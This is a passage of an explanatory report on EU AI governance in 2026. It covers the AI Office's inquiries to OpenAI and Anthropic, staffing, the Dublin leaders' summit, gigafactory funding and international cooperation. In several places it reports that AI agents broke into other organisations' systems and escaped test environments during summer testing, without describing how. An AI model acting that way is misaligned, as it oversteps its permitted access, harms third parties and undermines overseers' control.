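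Both companies have replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies". Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission may therefore be ready to test how far the exemption goes. As of 6 December it had publicly used only the mildest of its four powers.

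### About 40 people

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late September the New York Times still reported that the unit had about 40 people.

On 31 July the Commission had announced 38 more staff for the AI Office. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as a team to monitor AI companies. The Commission had earlier estimated that the AI Office's new tasks under the omnibus required 53 posts, of which it could fill 15 with staff from other work, leaving 38. If these are the same posts, the new staff are there to supervise chatbots and AI on large platforms, and the unit that examines the most capable models gained few people or none.

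The closest comparison within the Commission is the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, for which Virkkunen promised 200 people. A member of Parliament writing in European Business Review wanted at least as many in two of the AI Office's units. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

| Team | Staff |
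|---|---|
| AI Office, June 2026 | More than 140 |
| Its safety unit | Over 40 |
| Additional staff announced in July 2026 | 38 |
| Pour Demain's recommendation for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | At least 160 |
| Commission's target for the Digital Services Act team | 200 |

These figures do not show how many people are enough, because the two laws require different work. The platform team could also draw on the Commission's long experience of competition cases, while nobody had supervised the makers of the most capable models before.

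The AI Office has been slow to fill its senior posts. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, and the post was still vacant in May 2025, according to Euronews (2025). By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, held it. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit also lacked a head, although it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

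The Scientific Panel makes up for some of the shortage. Its 60 members include specialists in testing models and in cyberattacks, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations. But most work in universities and serve two-year terms. Fully evaluating one leading model would take a lot of their time, and the companies release several a year.

### Critics and replies

Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP who had tried to save the AI liability directive, is one of the sharpest critics, although he and von der Leyen belong to the same party. In autumn 2026 he said that the Commission's way of working did not suit such a fast-changing technology, and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times called the Act, once a model for other countries, a cautionary tale. According to Uuk, the article also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners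 had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

The open letter to the European Council, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, urges the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also complains that the EU relies on companies' own declarations. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic support this complaint, since the AI Office is learning about the break-ins mainly from the companies whose models carried them out.

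Virkkunen defended the Act as a sufficient answer to AI agents, and said in Dublin that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply. She also argues that European rules are not enough by themselves, because such incidents often cross borders and will probably happen again.

Comparison with the platform law weakens the complaint about speed. That law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken about as long from the start of its powers as it did with X. But under the AI Act, enforcement began a year after the companies' duties did, and that year ended just after the incidents.

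The complaint about capacity is more serious. A unit of 40 people can read documents and ask good questions, but it would struggle to evaluate several models at once while preparing two cases that the companies would probably fight in court. The Commission is not responsible for every weakness, though, because Parliament and the governments voted for the exemption for testing, and the AI Office cannot remove it however many people it hires.

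The Commission can also use the platform law for some products, such as ChatGPT, which it has designated a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface thinks this law is the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections or children. It does not regulate how companies build or train their models, so it would not help with a model's escape from a test environment. Böswald recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

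### What companies have changed

There is some evidence that the law has affected companies, mostly in what they tell the regulator. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, as the Act probably required, but it also told the public, so it might have informed the AI Office anyway. Better evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office less than it needed when they could choose which documents to hand over, and both answered once it had the power to insist. The Commission is now assessing whether those answers were good enough.

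The code's effect on safety practices is harder to show. Signing committed the companies to written methods for managing systemic risks, and xAI accepted the safety chapter even though it rejected the other two. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act was final, so such documents are weak evidence of the law's effect. The code's main contribution is that the AI Office can now ask whether a company follows its own framework. The escapes show that signing was not enough to make testing safe.

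Christoph argues that enforcement can change behaviour before any fine, because platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. AI companies may react the same way, but the AI Office has so far published very little about what it found.

Binding commitments may achieve more than a fine in response to the summer's incidents. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised to run dangerous tests only in environments that outside experts had checked, the Commission could make those promises enforceable without asking a court to decide whether the Act covers testing. The companies would have a reason to agree, to avoid a long case and a possible finding against them. But the commitments would bind only the companies that made them, and a vague promise would be worse than none, because the Commission would have closed its case in exchange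 for it.

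## June to December 2026: heads of government look for a common policy

While the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, the EU's heads of government took up AI themselves. They had discussed it before, for example in 2017, when they asked the Commission for a European approach. But António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). The discussion took place in Dublin on 13 November 2026.

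### Why AI reached the leaders

In June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign countries from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that this raised worries in Europe about depending on American technology.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a model off the European market, but it cannot make an American company keep supplying one when the US government forbids it. A European software firm whose product ran on one of those models would have had to move to another model or suspend its service. Most firms could cope with a two-week interruption. The bigger worry is that Washington could cut off supply again for longer, perhaps during a trade dispute.

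The second reason was that AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. According to the open letter to the European Council, which Uuk summarises, some of these systems were European.

Leaders were also afraid of falling behind. Mistral, the French company widely seen as Europe's best developer of AI models, trails its American and Chinese competitors. The European Council told the leaders in a note that companies outside Europe supply computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). These are nearly all the things a company needs to build or run a leading AI system.

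These worries lead to different policies. A government that fears another cut-off wants European suppliers, even if they are worse or more expensive. One that fears escaped agents wants stricter supervision of the strongest models, whoever makes them. One that mainly fears falling behind wants investment, and often fewer rules.

### Von der Leyen's call to pace the strongest models

In September von der Leyen called for pacing the most capable AI models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Pacing means developing them slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

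The AI Act does not give the Commission the power to limit how fast a company trains new models. Most training also takes place outside the EU, before a model goes on the market. Von der Leyen's idea therefore goes further than that of Virkkunen, who defended the Act as sufficient a month later.

Pacing would work only if the United States, and probably China, took part. The Commission has a credibility problem in asking for this, because slowing frontier development would also give European developers time to catch up. American officials could easily see the proposal as a competitor's attempt to close the gap. The safety argument may still be right, but it would be more persuasive if the EU said the same limits would apply to any European model that reached the frontier.

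### Who was preparing a common policy

The 2018 plan had provided for a small "Sherpa Group" of officials. In 2026 the AI Board was the best documented channel between the Commission and national officials. The Commission says the Board's role extends beyond regulation to advising governments on innovation policy, international partnerships and other strategic questions.

The Board's meetings do not fit well with the leaders' schedule, however. The Board met on 18 November, five days after the leaders met in Dublin, and is not expected to meet again until early March 2027, after the leaders return to AI on 5 February. Its sub-groups can work in the meantime, but the leaders' staff and the ambassadors in Brussels will probably do most of the preparation.

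The Commission also set up an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which was due to hold its first meeting online on 23 April 2026. It advises on the Frontier AI Initiative, a programme the Commission announced in October 2025 to strengthen Europe's position in the most advanced AI. The forum's members are European AI developers, investors, industrial companies, researchers and think tanks, and representatives of the governments and the Commission. According to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, members had to apply, and the Commission wanted senior people.

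The forum has produced a report with recommendations. According to the European Commission, the AI Office plans to rank them by priority and work with others to carry them out. The recommendations are useful, but they do not bind governments, which are only one of many groups in the forum.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the German software company SAP, became the special envoy for industrial AI in June. He presented his approach to the AI Board on 18 November, and his blueprint for an industrial AI strategy came out at the end of the month. Its main message is that Europe should lead in transforming the industries where AI has the greatest potential (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*,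 2026).

The forum and the envoy have different ideas of where Europe should compete. The Frontier AI Initiative focuses on the most advanced models, which are very expensive to develop and which several American and Chinese companies already make. The envoy wants to use AI in sectors such as manufacturing, where European companies have customers, machines and data. This approach is probably cheaper, and it could succeed even if the underlying models were American. But a factory that runs on an American model is vulnerable to the kind of cut-off that happened in June, so the industrial approach needs at least an adequate European model as a fallback.

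The Transformative AI Strategy for Europe is a third document in circulation. One of its authors gave the AI Board an overview on 18 November. Despite its title, there is no sign that the governments have adopted it, and the presentation did not make it EU policy.

### The Dublin meeting

Ireland held two AI summits in Dublin that autumn. The first, on 14 October, was a large event for politicians, companies, investors and academics (Irish Presidency's *International AI Summit*). The second, on 13 November, was an informal meeting of the 27 leaders, chaired by Costa and hosted by the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin.

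Two outsiders briefed the leaders. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, was to speak about Europe's position in the global AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible and who now warns of its dangers, was to cover safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the wider effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Mensch has an obvious interest in European money and contracts going to European AI companies, as would almost any European developer of leading models.

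Competitiveness came first on the agenda. After the meeting Costa said that Europe had to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and attract more public and private investment. The leaders also discussed children's rights, democracy, market concentration and cybersecurity. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said that "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed".

The leaders made few decisions. Informal meetings normally produce no formal conclusions, and the leaders did not settle how governments and private investors would share the cost of building European AI. Ukraine also took up part of the day. American envoys had come to Dublin to meet President Zelenskiy, and a dispute over a European envoy for the peace talks overshadowed the AI discussion (Euronews, *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit*, 2026). The most concrete result was a European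 team for those talks, made up of the EU institutions and five countries, including Britain.

The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium. AI's effects on society will also be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year. Von der Leyen promised an ambitious financing proposal for the next leaders' meeting, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

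It would be unfair to call the meeting a failure for this reason. The leaders cannot pass laws, and a first discussion rarely ends in a budget. But the five parts of a common policy that have come up so far need agreement from very different people:

| Part of the policy | What is on the table | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centres | Seven gigafactories | Governments and private investors |
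| Long-term funding | €500 billion, partly from the next EU budget | All 27 governments, Parliament and private investors |
| Buying European | Public contracts for European AI companies | Each government for its own purchases; the Council and Parliament for a common rule |
| Pacing the strongest models | Von der Leyen's September call | The United States at least, and probably China |
| International rules | A global agreement on AI | The United States, China and many others |

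The leaders can settle none of these alone, although they have the most influence over the budget.

### Seven gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre with advanced processors, cloud services and fast connections, where companies could train large models. The Commission plans seven of them. In January 2026 EU governments gave final approval to a change in the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, that makes them possible (Council of the EU's *Press releases and statements* (2026)).

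Ten months later the plan was still not fully under way, because the governments were fighting over how much to spend on competitiveness in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Settling the legal basis had been easier. Under its InvestAI programme, the Commission had promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. In Dublin von der Leyen put the sum for the seven sites at around €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion each.

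A sum to be "mobilised" normally includes private money that the Commission expects public money to attract. The €30 billion is therefore a forecast rather than a budgeted amount, and the total will be lower if investors hold back.

European investors may well hold back. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) reports that, according to the European Council's note, they had not yet matched some large, high-risk investments, which investors from outside the EU often fund. If foreign investors pay for European data centres, Europe gets the computing power but loses some control over it.

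Gigafactories would also remove only part of the dependence that alarmed the leaders. A European company could train its model in Europe without an American cloud provider. But the processors inside the gigafactories would still mostly come from foreign suppliers, and a government that can block access to a model can also block exports of chips. Losing access to a model takes effect at once, while a data centre that already has its chips can keep running for years after an export ban.

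The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025, aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. A law of this kind can speed up permits, but it provides no funding.

### The €500 billion and the next budget

Von der Leyen said in Dublin that Europe needed at least €500 billion in investment, but reports differ on what the money is for. Xinhua describes it as the cost of Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty. The Austrian press agency APA, in trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), says the EU needs it to stay competitive in AI, for example through more computing power and its own leading models. Neither report gives a timeframe.

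The figure has no stated period or definition, so it is as hard to judge as the 2018 investment target was. It is 25 times that annual target but, by the OECD's broad count, less than the EU already invests in two years. Von der Leyen's financing proposal should at least include a definition of what counts and a deadline.

The money is supposed to come from private investors and from the EU's next long-term budget, in particular a new European Competitiveness Fund. The long-term budget caps EU spending for seven years. It needs Parliament's consent and the agreement of all 27 governments, so a single government can hold it up, which was not the case with the AI Act. Money for AI also competes with farm payments and aid to poorer regions, which many governments would be more reluctant to lose.

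Costa invited the leaders to a special meeting on 26 and 27 November to discuss that budget and Ukraine's financing needs for 2027 (Costa (2026), in *Special European Council of 26-27 November 2026*). Even if they agreed quickly, the money would not be available until the new budget starts on 1 January 2028.

This does not fit the envoy's warning. Twelve to 18 months from the end of November 2026 is between November 2027 and May 2028, so if he is right, the Competitiveness Fund will start paying out around the time it is too late. Deadlines like his are often partly rhetorical, and nobody can say precisely when a country has lost a technological race. Still, a government that takes the warning seriously would have to find most of the money for 2027 at home or from private investors. That would favour the countries with the largest budgets, which a common policy was supposed to avoid.

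### Buying European

France has made the most specific proposal that does not depend on the EU budget. After the Dublin meeting, President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe should give its technology companies their first big contracts if it wants them to grow at home. He also called for faster decisions and for European companies to have computing power, capital and customers within Europe. He and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to bring European technology leaders together in Paris on 2 December.

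The argument is reasonable because young AI companies need large, reliable customers, and governments are among the largest. Each government can also act on the argument without waiting for the other 26, at least within the EU's rules on public contracts.

But a common rule to buy European would help France, where Mistral is based, more than countries such as Slovakia, whose ministries might have to use a weaker or more expensive model to support a French company. A weaker model may be good enough for sorting routine letters, but using one to analyse hospital scans could harm patients.

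The June cut-off makes Macron's case stronger for some uses. A tax office or an emergency service might reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that no foreign government can switch off. A sensible common policy would therefore probably start with essential public services, where continuity matters most, and leave other buyers free to choose. That would give European companies less business than Macron wants, but governments without a leading AI company of their own would find it easier to accept.

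### More rules or fewer

The talks on the AI omnibus had shown how much the governments disagreed about regulation. The agenda in Dublin again included both regulatory burdens and safeguards.

European industry complains mainly about the high-risk rules, while the rules on systemic risk apply mostly to American companies. Leaders can therefore ask for lighter rules for a factory in Bavaria and stricter checks on OpenAI without contradicting themselves.

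That arrangement may not last if the investment plans work. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect their own developers. If the gigafactories help produce several European makers of leading models, more governments will have a company at home that wants lighter rules. The leaders would do well to settle now how strictly the EU should supervise such models, while few of them have such a company to protect.

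The open letter's signatories dispute the supposed trade-off and argue that full enforcement would benefit European companies. This is plausible for buyers of AI, who cannot test a leading model themselves, and for smaller developers, who fall outside the strictest duties. It is less obvious for Mistral, which would face the same checks as its much richer rivals if its models reached the threshold.

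### The search for an international agreement

Costa wanted the leaders to discuss how the EU could "contribute to international cooperation on AI governance" (The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026)). The Commission has sought a global agreement on AI for some time. Its main argument is that fierce competition leads companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, because they fear losing ground. If every developer had to do the same tests, none would fall behind by doing them.

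The Trump administration has not been persuaded. But the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The Financial Times reported that the EU hoped their victory would make an agreement more likely. Von der Leyen called work with Congress an opportunity but said it would take time. Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

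The election probably helps the EU less than the Commission hopes, because the president, not Congress, negotiates for the United States. Congress could still help by passing rules on testing and incident reports that resemble the European ones, but it would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

Several international efforts already exist, but the broad ones are weak and the more specific ones are small. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in 2026, brought together representatives of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026)). It was a forum for discussion and had no binding force.

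Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, four days before the Dublin meeting. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

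Canada is one of the six countries, so at most five of the EU's 27 governments signed. Some of the others may have seen no need to, because the AI Act already contains similar duties. The Call adds little to OpenAI's and Anthropic's duties in Europe, but it could matter more in countries without such a law, such as Canada. Still, if the EU wants others to accept common rules, it is awkward that most of its members did not join an initiative led by one of them.

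Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter calls on the EU to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks and finance ministries monitor risks to the world's financial system. That board cannot force countries to act either, but its members regularly exchange information and work out common standards. An AI version could be useful even before a treaty, for example by warning all members when a model escapes from a test in one country. The EU could contribute more information than most members, since its AI Office can demand it from developers. It would first have to decide what the Commission may share, because companies hand over trade secrets and security details in confidence.
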